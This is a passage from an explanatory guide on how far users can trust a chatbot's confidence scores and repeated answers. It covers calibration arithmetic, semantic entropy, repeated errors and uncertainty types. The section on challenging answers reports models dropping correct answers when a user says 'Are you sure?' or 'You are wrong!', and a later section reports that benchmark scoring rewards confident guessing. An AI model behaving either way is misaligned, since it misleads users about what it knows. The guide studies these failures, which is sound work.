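The last row also includes the evidence from right answers. Each right answer at 90% divides the odds of the alternative by 1.5, so one error among ten answers leaves the evidence about 10 to 1 in favour of the score. Four errors among ten make it about 22 to 1 against. The ratios also depend on which alternative is chosen. If it is an accuracy of 80%, the ratios after one error are only 2 and 20.

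A right answer given with 35% confidence is even weaker evidence that a system is underconfident. If the score is accurate, 35% of such answers should be right, and the chance of at least one right answer among ten is nearly 99%. One right answer is only 1.7 times as likely if the true accuracy is 60%, the same alternative as before, as it is if the true accuracy is 35%. The system is underconfident if clearly more than 35% of its answers with that score are right, which one answer can't establish.

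These calculations hold only if the user didn't choose the answers because of how they turned out. Dawid's theorem allows almost any rule for choosing which days' forecasts to include in a test, as long as the choice comes before the outcome. Someone who chooses afterwards can include only the failures and make any forecaster's success rate zero. People make a similar selection when they share screenshots of a chatbot's worst mistakes. Out of a million answers with a well-calibrated confidence score of 99%, about 10,000 will be wrong, so a screenshot of one of them is almost no evidence against the score.

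After the mistake about the organ, the user might still suspect that the system is bad at church history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that when someone picks out an unusual group after seeing the results, it may be unusual because of a failing in the system or just by luck. She can find out which by testing the system on new church history questions, leaving out the one that made her suspicious.

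No number of answers can prove whether the scores are accurate. Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, notes that any finite run of results is compatible with any long-run frequency. Dawid advises naming in advance a result that would be very unlikely if the scores were accurate, and distrusting them if it happens. Four errors in ten answers scored 90% would be a reasonable choice.

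### Errors with a shared cause

The figures of 65% and 1.3% assume that the answers are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. But errors often share a cause. Suppose the user asks ten questions about the distribution agreement, and every answer depends on what "Trademarks" means. If the system has a 90% chance of reading the word correctly, she has a 90% chance of getting ten right answers and a 10% chance of getting ten wrong ones.

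A milder dependence arises when a user asks about only one kind of topic. Suppose many users each check ten answers with a confidence score of 90%. Four in five users ask only about common topics, where 95% of these answers are right, and the rest ask only about rare topics, where 70% are right.

| How the ten answers are related | At least one error | Four or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 1.3% |
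| Each user keeps to common or rare topics | 52% | 7% |
| One shared cause decides all ten | 10% | 10% |

The average accuracy is 90% in every row. When errors share causes, a user is more likely to see either no errors or many. Ten answers with no errors, or with many, are therefore weaker evidence about the average accuracy than they seem.

Shared causes also change the likelihood ratios. Ten independent errors at 90% would favour the rival hypothesis by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. But suppose all ten come from a single misreading of "Trademarks", and the rival hypothesis is that the system reads such terms correctly only 60% of the time. The ten errors then favour the rival by 4 to 1, the same as one error would.

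Even answers to questions that seem unrelated, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, may not be independent. Dawid cites J. M. Harrison's argument that one person's judgements about them are connected, because someone who is overconfident about one is likely to be overconfident about the other. Similarly, one flaw in a language model's training can affect its answers on many subjects. Before counting errors, the user should therefore consider how many separate causes those errors might have.

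## Asking again: what agreement and disagreement show

A user can ask the same question again even if she has no record of past answers and no way to look up the truth. If a chatbot first dates a church organ to 1871 and then to 1894, at least one of the dates is wrong. If it gives 1871 ten times, she knows its answer is stable. But all ten answers come from the same system, so if the first is wrong, the others may be wrong for the same reason.

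### Measuring the scatter

1. Ask the question several times, in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers are not part of the text the model works from. Random sampling has to be on, because greedy search would give the same answer every time.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, even if the wording differs.
3. Measure how widely the answers scatter over the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues measure the scatter with semantic entropy, which builds on a 2023 paper by three of the four researchers. They use a language model or a smaller program to check whether two answers imply each other, and group those that do. Semantic entropy is the entropy, in nats, of the groups' shares of the answers (minus the sum of p × ln p, as in the capital-of-France example).

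| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

For the 5/3/2 split, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights the answers by their token probabilities, but simple counts, which any chatbot user can make, worked about as well.

Without the grouping, differences in wording would look like doubt about the facts. In the same tests, entropy based on exact wording had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

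Differing answers to a repeated question suggest that the model is guessing. If one answer is far more probable than the rest, nearly every draw produces it, but if the model has learned nothing that favours a particular answer, the probability spreads out and the draws differ. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 what a protein called STARD10 does. In one answer it regulated the cell's internal skeleton, in another the shuffling of genes before reproduction, and in a third the handling of fats in the liver. STARD10 transports fats. When answers exclude one another, only one group can be right, so if ten answers split 5/3/2, at most five are correct.

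A few identical answers are weak evidence that a model answers a question consistently. A model that gives something other than its usual answer one time in ten will give three identical answers in a row 73% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. Even after ten identical answers, the rate of other answers could be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A user can do the same by hand for the one or two claims that matter to her.

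### When scatter is harmless

Some questions have several right answers. Ten requests for the name of a Dickens novel might produce ten different titles, which would give the maximum entropy of 2.30 without a single error. Other questions are ambiguous. "What is the population of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state, and a model that alternates between them may have both figures right. The variation then comes from the question, and the user can remove it by saying which Georgia she means.

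The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the grouping rule separated the two answers and the method wrongly reported a likely error. A reader would see that the answers are compatible.

### Errors that repeat

Models repeat many of their wrong answers when asked again, so agreement is not good evidence that an answer is correct. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in meaning, every time. They took the model's greedy answer to each question and randomly sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

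They then tested how well several methods detected each kind of error. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on science questions from SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

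The 0.46 for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. An error that never varies has a semantic entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with it. The other three rows are more informative because those methods don't count repetitions but also got worse. The decline for token probability is easy to explain, since a model repeats an answer when it gives that answer a high probability.

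Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

Suppose the system that answered 700 of a thousand questions correctly now answers each question ten more times. An answer is stable if all ten repeats have the same meaning as the original. If 80% of the right answers are stable, how much the user learns from stability depends on how many of the wrong answers are stable too.

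| | 25% of errors are stable | 60% of errors are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 560 | 560 |
| Stable and wrong | 75 | 180 |
| **Chance that a stable answer is right** | **88%** | **76%** |
| Unstable and right | 140 | 140 |
| Unstable and wrong | 225 | 120 |
| **Chance that an unstable answer is right** | **38%** | **54%** |

Agreement raises the chance of being right from 70% to 88% (560 ÷ 635) in the first column, but only to 76% (560 ÷ 740) in the second. If 80% of the errors were stable, the same share as for right answers, agreement would give the user no information about whether an answer is right.

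Treating the repeats as independent witnesses would greatly overstate the evidence for a stable answer. If ten independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, all gave the same answer to a yes/no question, the odds that it was right would be about 4,800 to 1. In the first column, the odds for a stable answer are only about 7.5 to 1. Asking a hundred times instead of ten would expose more of the errors that occasionally vary, but it would not expose an error that is repeated every time.

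The user can't work out these percentages from her own ten answers, but a supplier can by repeating questions with known answers and counting how many of the errors are stable.

### Repeated errors in newer models

On hard questions, agreement can be even weaker evidence of correctness than in the second column. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had collected them, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The table covers the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

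| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model's answers matched one another most often, but their agreement was the weakest evidence that they were right. Knowing that at least 80% of its answers matched raised the chance that they were right from 48% to 52%. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which versions of the models they used, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions with recorded versions. The larger model was again more consistent but no more accurate.

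Newer models make fewer errors on many tests, but they can repeat the ones they make. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on questions from the American law-school admission test, asking each question five times. On one test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got 97.4% right and gave the same answer all five times on 97.4%. When models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority of five answers corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers.

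Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi took eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, would be the same. If six of the eight are wrong, and five of those are 12 while one is 15, the chance is (5 × 4) ÷ (6 × 5), or 67%.

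Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The difference was nearly as large when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, which suggests that the rise did not come mainly from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving only the hard ones.

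Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. This helps the user, but the remaining errors are more often stable, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose reasoning raises a system's accuracy from 70% to 90% and the share of its errors that are stable from 25% to 60%, while 80% of right answers remain stable. A stable answer is then right 92% of the time, up from 88%, but agreement adds only two points to the 90% that the user could have assumed after one answer.

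Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for one wrong answer could explain why wrong answers agree so often. For each question, they estimated from other batches of answers how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. On GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities from Ding's data, and on competition mathematics it reproduced 59% to 78%. Differences in preference between the batches could explain the rest. For five newer open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

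If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, repeating the question more times makes the majority answer less likely to be right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of eleven has only a 25% chance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of 198 hard science problems for one small model and on 66% for another. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few problems.

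Common misconceptions are an obvious reason for a model's most frequent answer to be wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular mistakes. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on four models, little better than chance. Classifiers trained on the same models' internal activity reached 0.80 to 0.94, so the models held information about which answers were right that the variation in their answers did not reveal. But classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA did much worse on other sets of questions, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. The comparison with semantic entropy is also limited because two of its four models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

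A developer can even train a system to be more confident in errors that it repeats. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues distinguished "stably wrong" answers from "dispersed wrong" ones and trained models to reflect the difference in the confidence they state. When all ten answers to a question are wrong, the training target is 25% if they are identical and 0% if they all differ. This may describe the state of the model more faithfully, but a user who wants to avoid errors would prefer 0% in both cases. The training still reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.254 to 0.064.

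### Rewording the question and shuffling the options

Repeating a question changes only the random draw. Rewording it also changes the prompt, so it can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrase, even if the model gave that answer ten times under the original wording. It won't expose a misconception that comes back under every wording. A new wording can also change the meaning of the question by accident. The organ may have been built in 1868 and installed in 1871, so two different dates could both be right.

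The user can apply a similar test to the confidence score. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) argue that a score should stay the same when only the wording changes and differ when the answer has a different meaning. They tested five ways of producing scores on nine language models and found that methods with good calibration or a good AUROC often failed one of these checks.

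A simulation in the same paper shows how that can happen. It gave 100,000 imaginary questions random levels of difficulty and generated ten answers to each. One of the scores tested was simply the chance of answering that question correctly, so it was the same for right and wrong answers. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 both look excellent, but it was useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. To check for this, the user can offer the chatbot each date in a separate conversation and ask how likely that date is to be right. If 1871 and 1894 both get 90%, at least one of the scores must be far too high.

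With multiple-choice questions, she can also shuffle the options, because a model may repeat the same letter whatever option it stands for. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the original agreement therefore came from the options' positions. An answer that survives shuffling may still be wrong, because the model may choose the same wrong option wherever it appears.

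*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then tries to solve it. Models that could answer the original question sometimes failed the one they had just written. This and other tests measured whether a model's judgement of its own output matched what it had set out to produce. Among the ten models compared, the more consistent ones also tended to reproduce more mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier medical answers. This is a correlation in one field, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical chatbot for its consistency.

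### Challenging the answer

Many people ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" The question gives the model no new facts about the answer, but it does suggest that the user has doubts, and training on people's preferences can teach a model to give way to them. If the model changes its answer, the first answer may have been weak, or the model may just be responding to pressure.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) separated useful corrections from needless changes of answer. The researchers, who work for the technology company TELUS Digital, asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They then challenged each answer in two separate runs, once with "Are you sure?" and once with "You are wrong!"

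| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 2 right answers and corrected 7 wrong ones. A changed answer is therefore evidence against the first answer if it comes from Gemini 3 Pro, but close to evidence for it if it comes from GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady when asked "Are you sure?" but gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told that it was wrong.

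All four models have newer successors, and the results might differ on factual questions, so the table doesn't show how a user's own chatbot will respond. She can find out by challenging it on a few questions whose answers she already knows. Otherwise it is safer to ask for something she can examine, such as the calculation or the source of the date. When a chatbot keeps its answer, that is also weak evidence that the answer is right. After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro still had wrong answers to 24 of the 31 questions it had missed.

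### Asking a different model

A second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. To use this for detection, they added a classifier that read a second model's internal activity, which raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87.

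Later work is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the baseline rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

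These results are compatible with the 9.6% because the studies count different things. Suppose one model makes 100 errors and a second answers 70 of those questions correctly. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the other 30, they share 18 of the 100 errors. Tan and colleagues' figure is lower still, partly because they counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it every time. Their second model was also much larger than the first, so it probably had fewer errors to share.

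Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both sensibly give an event an 80% chance will both miss by 80 points if it doesn't happen. Even so, a second model's forecast may add little to the first.

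Shared training data is a likely cause. If a popular website gives the wrong date for the organ, models from different companies may all have learned it. In Ding's data, GPT and Claude models, at least the smaller ones, also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 49% of the questions and both choose the same wrong option on 3%. When they agree, their answer is therefore right 94% of the time (49 ÷ 52). Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 60% and both are wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option in 87% of those shared failures, an agreed answer is right only 78% of the time. When the models disagree, the first one's answer has about a 44% chance of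 being right in either case, so disagreement remains a good reason to look the answer up.

Choosing a second model involves a compromise between accuracy and independence from the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues got the best results with a larger model from a different family. A user would naturally choose an accurate model for a second opinion, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide.

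## Telling ignorance from other sources of doubt and error

Asking a system the same question again can show that it is unsure, but not why. If a chatbot gives three different dates for a church organ, it may have no information about the organ, or the church may have had more than one organ. Finding a source would help in the first case and asking a clearer question would help in the second, but a confidence score can be equally low in both.

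### The evidence behind a 50%

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. A second coin has never been tossed, and it may be bent. A sensible person would give either coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss.

One more head should change her estimate for the second coin far more than her estimate for the first. We can calculate how much with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which describes how plausible each long-run rate of heads is. The numbers a and b work like counts of heads and tails, and the chance of heads on the next toss is a ÷ (a + b). Under Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

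| | Tossed coin, Beta(500, 500) | Unseen coin, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| 95% range for the long-run rate | 47% to 53% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| Chance of heads after one more head | 50.05% | 66.7% |
| Chance of heads after ten more heads in a row | 50.5% | 91.7% |

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability the "weight" of the argument. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way. The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), distinguishes weight from the balance of the evidence, which is how far the evidence favours one answer over another. The evidence about the two coins has the same balance but different weight. Joyce argues that a probability with more weight behind it tends to change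 less when more evidence arrives, as in the table.

Weight makes no difference to a single bet on the next toss, since 50 cents is a fair price for a chance at a dollar with either coin. It matters to someone who can find out more before deciding. She would learn almost nothing from another twenty tosses of the first coin, but twenty tosses of the second might show that it nearly always lands heads. A chatbot could likewise give about 50% to two claims, that a couple's next baby will be a girl and that the organ was built before 1880. Research won't help with the first claim, but the parish records could settle the second.

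### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in what is being predicted, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, since no extra training text would help a language model predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy. More information does reduce epistemic uncertainty.

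A common formula divides the entropy of a prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if we knew which explanation was true. The epistemic part is the rest, and it grows as the explanations' predictions differ more. The table applies the formula to the two coins and to a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails.

| Coin | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
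|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed 1,000 times | 0.693 | 0.693 | under 0.001 |
| Unseen | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show with a case like the trick coin in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. By the formula, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum for the trick coin, because the two possible explanations predict opposite results. Other researchers measure it by how many explanations remain possible, so it is close to its minimum for the trick coin, which has only two explanations, and highest for the unseen coin. A third group measures how far the case is from the training data, so the trick coin's uncertainty could be high or low.

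Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the two estimates ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.999.

In conversation, whether uncertainty looks aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what the chatbot is allowed to do next. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. If the chatbot has to answer at once, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, because knowing more about films wouldn't help it work out which country the user means. If it can ask the user first, the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic.

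Some researchers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in ways that conflict with the usual definitions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls variation among random draws aleatoric and variation among rewordings epistemic. But if a chatbot gives three different birthdays for the same person, the variation comes from its lack of knowledge, since the real birthday isn't random. A supplier that reports "low epistemic uncertainty" should therefore say what it measured.

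*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division "too crude" for language models, and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces it with three sources: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in generating the answer. Ambiguity seems worth separating. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that common uncertainty measures, even in combination, could not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Programs that predict a model's errors did better when they also had a signal of whether the question was ambiguous.

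The older division is still useful. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where a model looks surest, it found that models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms help researchers decide, for example, which training data to collect next. A chatbot user has the more practical question of what information is missing and where she could get it.

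### What is missing and how to get it

| Cause of the doubt | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the fact | The date of a village organ | Find a source, such as the parish records |
| The question is ambiguous | The population of "Georgia" | Say which Georgia |
| The supplied information doesn't settle it | A contract clause without its definitions | Supply the rest of the contract |
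| The fact has changed | A pharmacy's Sunday hours | Find a current source and check its date |
| Nobody knows | House prices in five years | Ask for a range, and plan for more than one outcome |

Ambiguous questions are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5 distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 57% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but adding the country or the year to a question still takes little effort.

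A model can also draw a firm conclusion from information that doesn't settle the question. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short stories that each left a question open. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the stories when it answered in a sentence and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of them. But it gave the rating without stating an answer first, so some of the 5s could mean that it was sure the question was open. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better.

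When a fact may have changed, the chatbot should say that its information could be out of date. *DeclineCraft* (2026) distinguishes this from denying that something exists. If a user asks about a phone released after the model's training data was collected, the chatbot can correctly say, "I have no information about that phone." If it says, "There is no such phone," it is wrongly inferring that the phone doesn't exist from its absence in the data. *DeclineCraft* doesn't count this denial as a correct abstention, even if it was true when the data was collected.

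For some questions, no source has the answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a set of 1,032 such questions, including ones about the future, scientific questions without a consensus, and questions purely of taste. A system can't honestly give a definite answer to these, but it can still give useful information, for instance that house prices have rarely fallen over five years, or what scientists disagree about.

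The user can ask the chatbot which case she is in, but the reply may be unreliable. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was clear but too hard for it. The researchers gave each label an F1 score, which combines how often the model was right when it used the label with how many of the relevant questions it caught. On questions that needed factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% for recognising flawed questions and 29% for recognising its own ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% and 67%.

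Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise flawed questions reasonably well but their own ignorance much less reliably. Even the first conclusion looks generous, because a model that gave every question the same label would score 67% under their formula. On the factual questions, the 18 models scored between 45% and 78% at recognising flawed questions, and none scored clearly above 67% at recognising their own ignorance. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

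### Errors on questions a model can answer

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the system lacked the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors caused by ignorance from errors a model makes despite having the knowledge. In their *HACK* paper of October 2025, Simhi and colleagues also classified errors by the model's certainty, which gives four kinds of wrong answer.

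| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test for knowledge, the researchers asked each question six times, once with greedy search and five times with random sampling. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if none were. The main tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with trivia questions from TriviaQA and search queries from Natural Questions. The models had the knowledge for about two thirds of the trivia questions and one third of the search queries. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between, and the researchers set those aside.

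The researchers then put each known question into a different prompt. Some prompts asked for accurate answers, some imitated an ordinary request for help, and one described two students taking a hard exam and included spelling mistakes. The models got 4% to 6% of the known trivia questions wrong and 7% to 14% of the known search questions. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

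Six right answers are good evidence that a model can produce a fact, but a model that gives six wrong ones may still have some trace of it. The researchers therefore checked their categories with steering, the kind of intervention that Kumaran and colleagues used to change how often Gemma 3 abstained. They shifted each model's internal activity away from its average on wrong answers and towards its average on right ones. This might bring out a right answer that the model has stored somewhere, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

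On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the errors made from ignorance. (The paper's introduction gives up to 22% and less than 8%.) The difference was consistent across all three models and every type of prompt, which supports the distinction between the two groups. But steering left about four fifths of the errors made despite knowledge uncorrected, so it can't confirm that a model knew the answer in a particular case. Almost any method might also correct a model more easily on questions it usually gets right.

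The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They did not use verbal confidence, which may partly reflect how readily a model commits to an answer. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

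The 9% to 43% is a share of the errors that models make despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, not of all errors or all answers. Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong when the prompt changes. Between 9 and 43 of those errors would have high certainty, or about 1% to 4% of the questions it could answer. These errors are rare, but users can't identify them from a certainty score.

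High-certainty errors also tend to recur across prompts. Across pairs of prompts for Natural Questions, 13% to 41% of the questions with a high-certainty error under at least one prompt had one under both, compared with 4% to 14% for random samples of the other errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had already found this pattern with two prompts in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They also found that training a model to follow instructions made its errors look more certain. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from its instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9.

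The two causes of error need different remedies. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise to the start of prompts that had produced errors. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge but only 1% to 3% of those made from ignorance. A more careful prompt can therefore help when the model has the relevant fact, but otherwise the model needs a source.

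Earlier mistakes in a conversation can also cause new ones. The same researchers took questions the model could answer and put three other questions with wrong answers before each one. The model then got 11% to 24% of the original questions wrong. A user who notices a mistake can avoid this by asking her next question in a new conversation.

She usually can't tell which cause produced a particular error, because the test for knowledge requires the right answer. The results are also narrow, because the models were small, the answers were at most five tokens long, and the researchers chose the prompts to induce errors. Volunteers rated the everyday prompts as neutral, but errors that arise naturally may have other causes. The test for knowledge also showed the models three sample questions with answers, while the later prompts showed only one, and this difference may explain some of the changed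 answers.

### Why systems answer without knowing

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 when his birthday was and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues give two explanations for such answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If the training text mentions 20% of birthdays exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

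Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but their second explanation is that common tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

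They propose that tests should state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the same model would gain 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

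*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) builds a similar incentive into training by giving a reward of 0.2 to 0.8 for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of 0.8 for "I don't know" makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer faces the same kind of choice, but weighs the harm a mistake would do instead of a penalty.

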